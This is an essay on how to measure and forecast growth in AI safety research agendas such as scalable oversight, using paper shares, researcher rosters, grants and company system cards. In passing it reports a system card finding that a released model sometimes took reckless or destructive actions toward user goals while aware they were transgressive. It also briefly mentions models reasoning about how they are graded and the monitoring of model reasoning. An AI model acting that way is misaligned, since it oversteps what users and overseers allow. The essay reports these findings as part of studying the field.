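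Papers also change between versions. The tracker's compilers could not retrieve the full text of 45 of the 999 safety papers from 2026 because their titles had changed significantly between the first version and the final one at ICML. The tracker's classifier reads only titles and abstracts, so a revision can move a paper into or out of an agenda. The final version is the natural choice for counting conference papers because it doesn't change after publication. For preprints, the first version is safer because authors can revise them years later. A judge who reads the latest version in 2029 may find that the abstract of a 2026 paper now includes a popular term that the original lacked.

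Many papers concern more than one agenda. Using a debate protocol to train a model, for example, is both scalable oversight and alignment training. The tracker assigns each paper to a single subdomain, so the subdomain totals add up to the overall total, but a paper that fits two subdomains is counted in only one. The frozen definition from the previous section requires only that scalable oversight be *a* main aim, so it would include some papers that the tracker puts in other subdomains. The 164 papers in the tracker's category are a good place to start a recount, but 164 shouldn't be used as the forecast's starting value. Papers could also be split between agendas, though two judges will seldom agree on the fractions.

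Papers also take time to reach the index. NeurIPS takes place in December, so a tracker checked on December 31 will probably lack papers from the year's largest conference, as this one does now. Preprint indexes and citation databases also have backlogs. The solution is to check the source some months after the year ends, for example on March 31, and to allow the same delay for the starting year.

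### Conferences that change size

An agenda's raw paper count depends partly on how many papers conferences choose to accept. According to the tracker, acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30% while the number of accepted papers rose from 2,701 in 2019 to 12,249 in 2025. In effect, organizers let the conferences grow with the number of submissions.

ICLR may not be able to keep accepting the same share of submissions. In a document explaining its new rules, STOC's program committee puts ICLR's submissions at 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR's 2026 main track had 5,355 papers, about 27% of submissions. At the same rate, ICLR 2027 would have some 16,000 papers, and an agenda with a constant share of them would triple there in a single year. If the organizers keep the conference at its present size, the acceptance rate drops to about 9% and the same agenda doesn't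 grow at all. The organizers' decision could affect a December 2026 forecast about scalable oversight more than everything the forecaster knows about the agenda, and no forecaster has special insight into what they will decide.

Dividing by all accepted papers, or by all safety papers, removes most of this effect, but a much stricter conference may still favor some kinds of work over others. For instance, theory papers might fare better or worse than large experiments when reviewers reject nine submissions out of ten.

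### Counts before and after AI-assisted writing

ICLR's submissions tripled within a year, and AI tools that help people do research and write it up are probably the main reason. Growth in arXiv submissions has also sped up. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions roughly doubled in eight years and then again in two, so annual growth rose from about 10% to about 40%. Boboris names advanced AI tools as one of the causes.

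Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited how often one person can submit. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) gave the limit as two papers a month and noted that it applies to the submitter rather than to every author, so members of large groups can take turns. The total has not fallen so far. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October. One month isn't enough to judge the limit, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. But forecasts based on preprint counts now rely on data from before and after a rule change, and the rule may change again before 2028 because arXiv describes it as a stopgap.

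Theoretical computer science had a similar jump despite efforts to prevent one. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. For 2027, its committee limited authors to five papers each, made submissions public under the authors' names and required a video of an author explaining the work. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without such rules. The public list of submissions has 1,665. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%.

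Some of the additional papers contain real results. The STOC committee's complaint is that people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems, or solve them, without understanding them. Other papers contain no real results. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) collected 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and 10 arXiv papers with telltale leftovers, such as a note that all the values in a table are simulated placeholders or a blank where a result should be. Shah doesn't claim that AI wrote them or that anyone meant to deceive. Twenty submissions are a tiny part of 60,000, but Shah could find only papers with the evidence still in the text.

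A raw count gives a paper with a real result the same weight as one with a table of placeholders. Before AI tools spread, a paper also took a fairly stable amount of someone's time, so twice as many papers suggested roughly twice as much effort. That inference no longer holds, because the tracker's 2022 papers all predate ChatGPT, while its 2026 papers come from a year in which AI could do much of the writing and a good part of the research. The ratio of the two counts reflects both the growth of the agenda and the drop in work per paper, and the counts alone can't separate them.

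Peer review filters out some of the weakest work, which is a reason to count accepted papers rather than submissions or preprints. But if the acceptance rate stays the same, accepted papers double when submissions double. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) put submissions to ICML 2026 at over 24,000. The conference accepted roughly a quarter of them, in line with earlier years.

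Reviewers' use of AI seems to be less of a problem for counts. At ICML 2026, the organizers randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to a policy that prohibited language models and others to one that allowed limited help from them. Dudík reports that the choice of policy had near-zero effects on which papers were accepted. But 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, so the experiment measures only the effect of the policy. The effect of AI reviewing itself could be larger.

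Shares are more reliable than counts here as well. If AI tools allow every researcher to write twice as many papers, each agenda's count doubles and no share changes. Shares do change if the tools speed up some agendas more than others. Work that needs only a computer and access to a model is easier to speed up than work that needs people, and scalable oversight includes both kinds. An experiment in which one model judges a debate between two others can run overnight, whereas recruiting and paying human judges takes weeks. The agenda's share could rise because its model-only experiments have become easier to run, or fall because another agenda's have become easier still. A headcount would help distinguish such a shift from an influx of researchers.

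### A paper measure for scalable oversight

For the forecast about scalable oversight, the best of these measures is the topic's share of the safety papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in a calendar year. The count must include all three conferences, and the judge should read the data on March 31 of the following year. The starting value can come from 2025, the last complete year, or from 2026 if the forecaster is willing to wait for NeurIPS. Waiting is worthwhile because 2025 predates more of the steep rise in AI-assisted papers.

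The judge applies the frozen definition to each paper's final title and abstract and counts each match once, in the year of its conference. The judge should search the tracker's truthfulness class as well as its safety class, because searching the safety class alone would miss a few papers. For example, a paper on debate might be classed under truthfulness if its abstract is about getting models to give true answers. The judge should add any matches from the truthfulness class to the agenda's count and the safety total, in both years.

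The forecaster should also write down the number of papers behind each percentage. A share of 7% can mean 3 papers or 117, so a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell whether a rise to 9% came from one more paper or from dozens.

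## Measuring growth in people, money and use by AI companies

Paper counts became a worse measure of effort once AI tools could do much of the writing and some of the research. A forecaster can count the people who work on an agenda, the money that funders give it, or the AI companies that use its methods. These measures are closer to what doctoral students and funders want to know, but they are harder to look up because nobody publishes a yearly list of researchers, budgets or methods in use.

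### The public headcount

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 technical AI safety organizations, with a founding year, a research category and an estimated number of FTEs for each. The first version had 645 FTEs, 620 of them at organizations that were still active. A reader then noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese kept a single row of 30, and the corrected totals are 629 FTEs overall and 604 at active organizations. A curve fitted to the data gives 21% growth a year.

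McAleese had made a similar estimate in 2022, of about 300 technical FTEs. In a comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese put the growth rate in the 2022 model at 28% a year. That model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about a fifth below the corrected count of 604. Part of the gap, though there is no way to tell how much, comes from a change in method, because the 2025 dataset covers more organizations and makes a different assumption about their past size.

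The choice of growth rate can also change how a forecast resolves. Going from 300 to 604 in three years is growth of 26% a year, which falls between the fitted 21% and the old model's 28%. Over two years, 21% compounds to 46% and 28% to 64%, so a forecast that the field would "grow by at least half in two years" succeeds only at the higher rate.

The dataset is much less useful for a single agenda, because it assigns each organization only one category. All 40 FTEs at Anthropic count as interpretability, although the company also does other safety research. They make up a third of the 122 FTEs in the interpretability rows. If half of them worked on something else, the agenda would have 102. Scalable oversight has no category of its own. McAleese mentions it, along with adversarial robustness and jailbreaks, as an example of "Misc technical AI safety research", so the dataset has no starting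 value for the running example.

The history is also artificial. McAleese had one staff estimate per organization, for 2025, and used it for every year since the organization's founding. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, therefore has 30 safety FTEs in 2010. Applied to the interpretability rows, the method gives this series:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability FTEs, current staff projected back | 65 | 122 | 122 |

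The jump in 2024 comes from six organizations founded that year, each counted at its full 2025 size. The largest is Goodfire, with 29 FTEs. The method can't capture hiring at existing organizations, so the flat line afterward doesn't mean that nobody hired in 2025. A 2024 forecast that interpretability would gain staff by 2025 would have resolved as false on this series even if every organization on the list had doubled its staff.

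Readers raised several of these problems. One, who remembered the field in 2015, guessed that at most 30 people then worked on extreme risks from AI, compared with about 50 in the model. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and suggested that starting every organization at one FTE and having it grow linearly might be more realistic. The 2022 version did that. McAleese added that linear growth would be wrong for organizations that grow fast and then level off.

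Other readers thought the current figures were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with 30 in the dataset. Another, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, estimated that it had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with the dataset's 10. The same reader argued, and McAleese agreed, that the dataset counts people at AI safety organizations and leaves out academics who do safety research without calling it that. The dataset's estimates come from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and McAleese calls the final figure for each organization "an intuitive guess".

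A commenter also noted that the figure for technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in the 2022 version to more than 100 in the 2025 version. If each update finds people who had already been in the field for years, the commenter reasoned, the present count may be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese attributed the revisions to the longer list of organizations and the new way of projecting staff numbers back to earlier years. The new projection method raises past figures without implying that anyone is missing today, so the true undercount is probably smaller than the commenter's range, though it could easily be larger than two years of growth.

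Estimates for the companies differ even more. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) gives what it calls a rough estimate of their safety staff. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that estimate as about 373 full-time people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and notes that Olson didn't disclose a counting method or define a safety role. McAleese counts 85 at the first three companies, and xAI reportedly adds only two or three. The largest gap is at OpenAI, where McAleese counts 15 people and Olson roughly 200, some of whom may work on content moderation or policy. A forecaster who took the starting value from McAleese and the final one from Olson would calculate fourfold growth in about half a year.

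### A roster for one agenda

To settle a forecast about scalable oversight, a headcount needs to include each person's name, the fraction of their time they spend on the agenda, and the date the information applies to.

The names can come from the author lists of papers that met the frozen definition in the past year, from company and university team pages, and from training programs. SPAR, which matches people who want to enter the field with mentors for part-time research, publishes its mentors' names, employers and project topics. One entry lists Rishub Jain of Google DeepMind as mentor for a project on helping humans and AI systems identify harmful conversations together, tagged "Scalable oversight". The tag suggests that he works on the agenda but doesn't prove it, because SPAR's definition of scalable oversight may differ from the forecaster's.

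Counting full-time equivalents (FTEs) can give a very different growth rate from counting names. Suppose a roster lists nine people who work on scalable oversight: two full time, three half time, and four for a fifth of their time. The total is 2 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 4.3 FTEs. If the four occasional contributors go up to half time, the total rises by 28% to 5.5, with no new names. If instead five newcomers join for a tenth of their time each, headcount grows by 56% but FTEs by only 12%.

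The only good way to learn the fractions is to ask. A judge could email everyone on the roster, enclose the definition, and ask what share of their working time over the past three months met it. Some people won't answer, and some companies may not let them. The forecaster can give anyone who doesn't answer the average fraction reported by others at the same kind of organization, as long as the judge does the same when the question resolves. The response rate belongs next to the total, since a count based on 80% of the roster isn't comparable with one based on 40%.

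The forecaster has to take the first snapshot on the starting date itself, say December 31, 2026. Team pages show current staff, and people who leave the field may edit their profiles. Anyone reconstructing the 2026 roster in 2029 will therefore find the people who stayed more easily than those who left, which would make the starting value too low and the measured growth too high. The forecaster should save dated copies of the pages and decide in advance whether doctoral students, research engineers and managers count.

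Even a complete headcount leaves out work that researchers hand to AI systems. The alignment organization Resolution, in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, plans to spend part of its money on "tokens for semiautomated reasoning", meaning paid use of AI models. An organization like that can multiply its research without adding staff, but the growth would show up in its budget.

### Money announced, committed and paid

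Resolution's grant can also be measured in several ways. The announced sum is $160 million, of which $108 million is a base and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organization needs. A judge would have to get the amount paid so far from the funder or the recipient. The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups, so a judge who counts both the original grant and those smaller grants will count the same money twice.

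Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the Resolution grant as the funder's largest ever in AI safety. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it projects commitments of over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. This growth affects a funding forecast in the same way that growing conferences affect a forecast about papers. An agenda that kept a constant share of Coefficient Giving's commitments would receive about six times as much in 2026 as in 2024.

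An outside tally in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives a different total for Coefficient Giving, about $400 million in 2025, from 226 public grants made by two of its funds. The bulletin has no figure for unpublished grants. The two totals probably differ because the funds also pay for work outside the three areas that Coefficient Giving named. According to the bulletin, some money may also appear in two rows of its table, for example when one funder gives to another.

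The headline figure in *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) is the amount recommended for grants, an earlier stage than commitment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn. Its evaluators recommended $34.33 million in 2025, well above its advance estimate of $10 million to $20 million. When the fund announced the recommendations, recipients had received $6.15 million, or 18%. Another $9.71 million depended on matching donations from others, and the rest was pending. The research organization FAR.AI, for instance, was due $919,000, of which $719,000 was a matching pledge. The fund also notes that some recommendations may never become grants. It estimates $20 million to $40 million for its 2026 round, a range too wide to use as a starting value.

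The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute runs with companies and charities, started in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the British government. In February 2026 the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described £27 million as available, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Money that has been awarded may not have been paid yet, because recipients normally get it monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones, over six to 24 months, according to the institute's *How to apply*. Part of an award can also be computing credits, which have a list price but aren't paid in cash.

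Plans can fall through before they reach any of these stages. When the institute announced the first grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. It later said on its website that a similar program in 2026 was unlikely, although it expects to run other academic grant programs. A forecaster who included the second round in a funding total would have counted money the institute had not awarded.

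Commitments are the most practical stage of funding to use in growth forecasts, because announcements include conditional money and funders seldom publish payments grant by grant. A judge can count the conditional part of a grant once a public source confirms that the condition has been met. Past amounts can also change, so the forecaster should save a copy of the records behind the starting value. For example, Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research* reproduces a grant record that gives a total of $408,971 in its description but lists the amount as $444,000, with a note that the funder updated the amount in September 2025.

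### Assigning grants to an agenda

Even complete grant data don't show how much money an agenda received. In April 2025 the public database of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had fields for a grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, but not for its research agenda. A judge would have to read each of the 226 public grants from 2025 and decide which meet the frozen definition.

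The result depends heavily on which grants are counted. Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding work in 2024. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* went through the funder's grants for that year and found around $12 million for technical alignment and oversight projects, or 7% of that total. Both figures can be right, since the larger one includes training programs, computer security and much else. A forecaster who used the larger figure for technical alignment and oversight alone would start from a value about 14 times too high.

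Many grants support several agendas at once. Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations are for "general support", which the recipient can spend on anything it does. A Longterm Wiki record, *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026), lists a $28.675 million grant from Coefficient Giving in September 2025 that covers research, fellowships and governance over three years. FAR.AI's own announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), reports more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025. The Coefficient Giving grant makes up nearly all of that total, so adding the two figures would almost double the true amount.

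Some funders publish project titles but not individual grant amounts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing a little over $5 million, and one project title concerns scalable oversight. The best available estimate of that project's budget is the average, about $450,000, though the real figure could be half or twice that.

A judge can handle grants that only partly fund the agenda by calculating two totals. The lower total includes only grants whose public description is wholly about the agenda, and the upper total adds the full value of every other grant that mentions it. If both totals pass the threshold, or both miss it, the forecast has a clear answer. If only the upper total passes, the answer depends on which total is used, so the forecaster should specify one beforehand.

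AI companies don't publish safety budgets by agenda, and when a researcher moves from a nonprofit to a company, their salary no longer appears in public records. Philanthropic funding for scalable oversight could therefore fall while total spending on it rises. The set of funders also changes. The funder bulletin lists the OpenAI Foundation as giving nothing to AI safety in 2025 and an estimated $250 million in 2026. A forecast that counts only the funders active in 2025 will miss that money, but if it counts every funder, part of the measured growth will come from better public information about who gives.

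### One grant, two growth rates

Large grants often cover several years. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. A forecast can resolve differently depending on whether the judge counts such a grant in full in the year of the award or spreads it over its term.

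The first section used an invented starting value of $40 million for scalable oversight in 2026. In this example, the agenda's ordinary funding stays at that level, and on July 1, 2028, a funder commits another $80 million over three years.

| Funding in the year (invented figures) | 2026 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant counted at award | $40 million | $120 million | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
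| Grant spread evenly over 36 months | $40 million | $53 million | $67 million | $67 million | $53 million |

Under the first rule, funding triples by 2028 and falls by two-thirds a year later. Under the second, it rises by a third by 2028 and peaks in 2029 and 2030 at 1.67 times its starting value. A forecast that funding would triple by 2028 would therefore be correct only under the first rule. If only half of the grant were for scalable oversight, funding in 2028 would be $80 million under the first rule and $47 million under the second, and the forecast would be wrong under both.

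Spreading a grant over its term is usually the better rule, because researchers spend a three-year grant over about three years. The year of an award mostly reflects when the funder finished its paperwork. A new grant can still matter immediately to a doctoral student looking for a job, since an organization with three years of funding can start hiring. The starting value has to follow the same rule, so it must include the portions of multi-year grants from 2024 and 2025 that fall in 2026. Leaving them out would make the starting value too low and the measured growth too high.

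### Four kinds of evidence that companies use a method

A method can attract papers, people and grants without affecting any AI system that the public uses, so forecasting adoption requires observable evidence from the companies themselves. Four kinds of evidence are useful, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: a company publishes on the method, reports using it on a released model (for example, in a system card), writes it into its safety framework, and keeps a team on it. A system card describes a model's abilities, risks and test results. A safety framework sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to develop or release.

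Interpretability at Anthropic is a good test case because the company has worked on it for years.

| Evidence | The answer is yes if | Interpretability at Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | a paper or technical report from that year meets the agenda's frozen definition and has an author employed by the company | Yes |
| Use on a released model | a system card reports a result from applying the method to a model that the company has released | Yes |
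| Safety framework | the framework in force on the reading date commits the company to applying the method in stated circumstances | System cards can't settle it |
| Team | the company's website or a job advertisement from that year names a team whose main work meets the definition | Yes |

The first and last answers are easy because Anthropic has an interpretability team that publishes its research. The second comes from the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. According to the card, the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. This meets the criterion, which requires only that a company apply the method to a released model and report a finding.

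It is harder to judge whether a safety framework requires a method, because the judge has to find a commitment in the framework's own text. A sentence describing interpretability as promising isn't enough. The system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, covers tests related to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, but it also includes a broad alignment assessment, so a method can appear in the card without either framework requiring it.

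For scalable oversight, similar evidence leads to a different result. Anthropic also ran an automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and found a low level of misaligned behavior, close to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. An automated assessment might use AI systems to judge behavior that people can't reliably judge alone, or it might save people from reading thousands of easy transcripts. Under the frozen definition, only the first use counts, and unclear cases don't. It's unclear from the announcement which use this was, so the answer is no unless the full card describes a qualifying method. This matches the earlier finding of no documented use in production.

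These four kinds of evidence don't have to appear in order. A company can keep a team for years before it uses the team's method on a released model, or adopt a method from outside without publishing on it. Adding the yes answers into a score from zero to four would hide these differences. It's better to forecast how many companies show one kind of evidence. For instance, a forecaster could estimate the probability that at least two of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI will report using scalable oversight on a released model by the end of 2028. This also avoids defining growth as a doubling, which doesn't work when the starting count is zero.

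Companies edit system cards after publishing them. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and on September 9 revised the name and content of a section on verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. A judge who searched for the old name might find nothing and conclude that OpenAI had dropped the method. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview also lists corrections made after release, including to findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. The judge should save each card on the reading date and use that copy.

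IAPS's mapping of safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provides some history for comparing publications. It sorts papers from January 2022 to July 2024 by research approach, so it can show which agendas these companies published on before the current boom, but not whether they used the methods. The mapping may have missed relevant papers, so it is better evidence that a company published on an agenda than that it did not.

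### What disclosure laws add

Publishing a safety framework was voluntary until recently. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires it of companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The company must review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

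New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In both states the incident reports go to the authorities, so the judge of a forecast can't rely on seeing them.

For a forecast about adoption, the laws mainly guarantee that the judge will have a framework to read, along with some information about the tests behind a release. Neither law requires a company to name the research agenda behind a safety measure, or to publish how many people work on an agenda or what it spends on them. A company that uses scalable oversight every day can describe its safeguards against catastrophic risk without mentioning it.

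The laws can also create apparent growth. If a company used a method throughout 2025 but first described it in 2026, when SB 53 required it to publish more, a count of documented users would rise by one even though the company's use had not changed. Forecasts that start in December 2026 avoid most of this problem for California, but the New York law will come into force shortly afterward. The judge can check whether a newly published document describes a practice as new or long established, and correct the starting value if it is long established.

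### Choosing among the measures

For scalable oversight, the share of safety papers remains the best main measure, because the data are public and a second judge can repeat the count. Reported use on a released model is a good second forecast, because it is easy to check and the paper count doesn't measure use. A roster is worth compiling if the forecast is meant to guide hiring or careers. Funding is the least reliable of the four measures for this agenda, since much of the money goes to organizations that work on several agendas.

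The delays and costs in the table are rough estimates for one agenda, assuming the forecaster has already fixed the definition and saved the starting data.

| Measure | Delay | Cost of one count | Ease of manipulation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safety papers at three conferences | About three months after the year ends | A few days of reading | Moderate: authors can split one project into several papers or add a popular term to an abstract | Preprints, forum posts, unpublished company research and the work behind each paper |
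| Researchers in FTEs | One to three months after the snapshot | Several weeks of compiling names and writing to people | Moderate: people can overstate the time they spend on a fashionable agenda | Company staff who don't answer, people outside known groups and research done by AI systems |
| Grant commitments spread over their terms | Six months to a year after the year ends | One to two weeks of reading grant records | Easy for announced totals, harder for commitments with published terms | Company budgets, unpublished grants and the division of general support |
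| Companies that report using the method | Days after a system card appears | One or two days of reading | Easy: one sentence in a system card can be enough | Unreported use, smaller developers and how much the method affects decisions |

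## Agendas that are renamed, merged or split

A judge can apply these measures only if the agenda is still recognizable when the forecast resolves, which is a lot to assume in AI safety. The 2023 list *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* reports that "the live agendas have changed completely" since its compiler entered the field five years earlier. Some agendas end, but others get a new name, merge with a related agenda or become ordinary engineering. A judge in 2029 may have to settle a forecast about scalable oversight when few researchers still use the term.

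### Five kinds of change

An agenda is relabeled when researchers change its name without a matching change in the work. This has already begun for scalable oversight. Google DeepMind once listed "scalable oversight" among the subteams of its safety team. In December 2024, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at the company wrote about "Amplified Oversight" and noted that it was also called scalable oversight. The company's statement of its safety plans, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses the new name even for debate. In a footnote to *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain that they use the new name because "scalable oversight" can also mean overseeing a large number of inputs. The paper's title and abstract contain only the new name, so a search of titles and abstracts for the old one misses it.

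The people who survey a field sometimes rename its agendas. The 2023 list has an entry for "prosaic alignment", which covers RLHF and similar ways of training current models to behave better. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* calls the entry "iterative alignment", and a footnote explains that "prosaic alignment" had garbled its source, a post about aligning prosaic AI. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* keeps the newer name and describes the agenda in the same words as the 2023 list, "nudging base models by optimising their output".

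In a merger, two or more agendas continue as one. The 2023 list had separate entries for Open Agency Architecture and provably safe systems, both of which aimed to prove formally that an AI system's actions are safe. The compiler hoped they would merge. In May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced a common name and structure: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The paper names seven earlier lines of work as central examples, and its 17 authors include at least one from each. In the 2024 list, a single entry, "Guaranteed safe AI", replaces the earlier two.

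That merger was loose, as Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI a family of approaches. It was soon partly reversed when the 2025 list gave a separate entry to Scientist AI, the agenda led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's 17 authors. The list has 2 outputs for Scientist AI and 5 for guaranteed safe AI.

It is even harder to say what has merged into scalable oversight. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) places debate, amplification and weak-to-strong generalization under that heading. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) includes debate and amplification but puts weak-to-strong generalization under a separate heading, "Alignment Generalization". *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) treats scalable oversight as one approach to weak-to-strong generalization. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*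 (2024) treats scalable oversight as part of "superalignment", the problem of aligning systems more intelligent than people. These four papers appeared within a year of each other. A resolution rule based on which agenda contains which would give different results depending on which paper the judge consulted.

An agenda splits when it continues as several agendas. The 2024 list had one entry for capability and safety evaluations and another for red-teaming. By 2025, the *Evals* section of Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety had 12 entries. The 11 entries other than red-teaming have 126 outputs, some of which may be counted more than once. "Capability evals", the entry whose name is closest to the 2024 one, has 34, so someone who tracked the agenda by name would miss nearly three-quarters of the work.

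Part of that split was editorial. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the compilers split and merged many agendas, and gave evaluations a section because the topic had become "so massive". A new entry can therefore mean either that researchers have formed a separate agenda or only that a list had become too long.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a clearer case of researchers establishing a separate agenda. In 2023 the list had its forerunners under different headings. Under "prevent deception" was an Anthropic agenda called "externalised reasoning oversight", which aimed to train models to reason in readable language so that people could supervise the reasoning. Another attempt to make written reasoning honest was under scalable oversight. In July 2025 the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) presented monitoring as a safety opportunity in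 its own right, and by the end of that year monitoring had an entry with 17 outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, then published *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). Some of this work still meets the frozen definition of scalable oversight, because a model's reasoning can help a supervisor judge an answer that is too hard to check directly. Papers that search the reasoning only for signs of sabotage don't meet it.

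Absorption happens when an agenda's methods become part of ordinary AI development. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the history of RLHF. In 2017 researchers used people's preferences to train programs that played Atari games. Soon afterward others proposed learned reward models as a way to study alignment, and from 2019 AI labs applied the method to language models. After ChatGPT, RLHF accounted for much of the interest in post-training (all training after a model's initial training on text). Lambert now calls it "just one piece of post-training" and notes that people use the name loosely for several overlapping methods. Absorption drove the rise from 25 RLHF papers to 1,777.

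Changes to an agenda's name or scope make headcounts nearly meaningless. The 2023 list gives a guess of about 1,000 people working on prosaic alignment, and the 2025 list gives more than 500 "in some sense" for iterative alignment, mostly in companies' post-training teams. The difference probably comes from how the compilers counted those teams.

In the last kind of change, researchers adopt a fashionable name for work that developed without it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace one example in *Mechanistic?*. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of articles on vision models. He wanted to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Language researchers had been analyzing the insides of their models since at least 2016 and had a popular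 workshop by 2018. Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021. The community that formed around this work brought energy, students and grants, and many established researchers began to use the new label.

Saphra and Wiegreffe find that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways. The narrowest meaning covers research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model, and a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The third covers any work by the mechanistic interpretability community, and the fourth covers all interpretability research. If a forecaster predicted in 2020 that mechanistic interpretability would grow, hundreds of papers could have counted toward that forecast only because researchers had changed their vocabulary. A later paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), proposes a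 strict technical definition that excludes concept-based interpretability, but a judge can't apply it to a forecast whose author had a different meaning in mind.

The language researchers' work was at least closely related to Olah's. The compiler of the 2023 list complained that people were borrowing terms more loosely, saying that "AI safety" had been stretched so far that the field had partly abandoned it, and that "alignment" was now attracting opportunists because it brought "money and goodwill".

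### Telling a new name from new work

If a new term appears between the forecast date and the resolution date, the judge can check whether the people using it also used the old one. Rishub Jain mentors a project tagged "Scalable oversight" and is a first author of the paper on amplified oversight, which suggests relabeling. But this check can mislead, because people change topics and work on a topic can continue after a team dissolves. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, still had an entry in the 2024 list. A reader objected that OpenAI had dissolved the team, its leaders had left, and no new work toward its stated goal had appeared. Another commenter defended the entry because related work continued elsewhere in OpenAI and in the wider field. Checking the authors alone would not have settled the dispute, because the reader was asking about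 the team and its goal while the commenter was talking about the research.

References are a second clue, because papers that continue an old agenda tend to cite the same earlier work. References also change from year to year under the same name, so the judge needs to know how much overlap is normal. Suppose that 70% of the works cited in an agenda's 2025 papers are cited again in its 2026 papers under the same name. If 2026 papers under a new name cite 65% of them, probably little but the name has changed, but if they cite only 15%, the work may be new.

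A paper may also fail to cite older work because its authors don't know about it. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe language researchers' frustration with newcomers who reinvented their tools. One researcher complained that a paper ignored about five years of directly relevant work. Activation patching, a technique for testing what a part of a network does, had been applied to neural networks by two groups in 2020, but a prominent guide credited it to a 2022 paper. Comparing references would have classified much of this research as new, even though its methods and questions weren't.

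The judge can also compare the problems that papers set out to solve. This is easy for prosaic and iterative alignment, because the two descriptions are the same. The comparison can also show that an agenda has changed while keeping its name. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes two definitions of scalable oversight. In 2016 it meant making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. In 2022 it meant supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. An automatic grader for easy homework fits the older definition but has little to do with the newer one.

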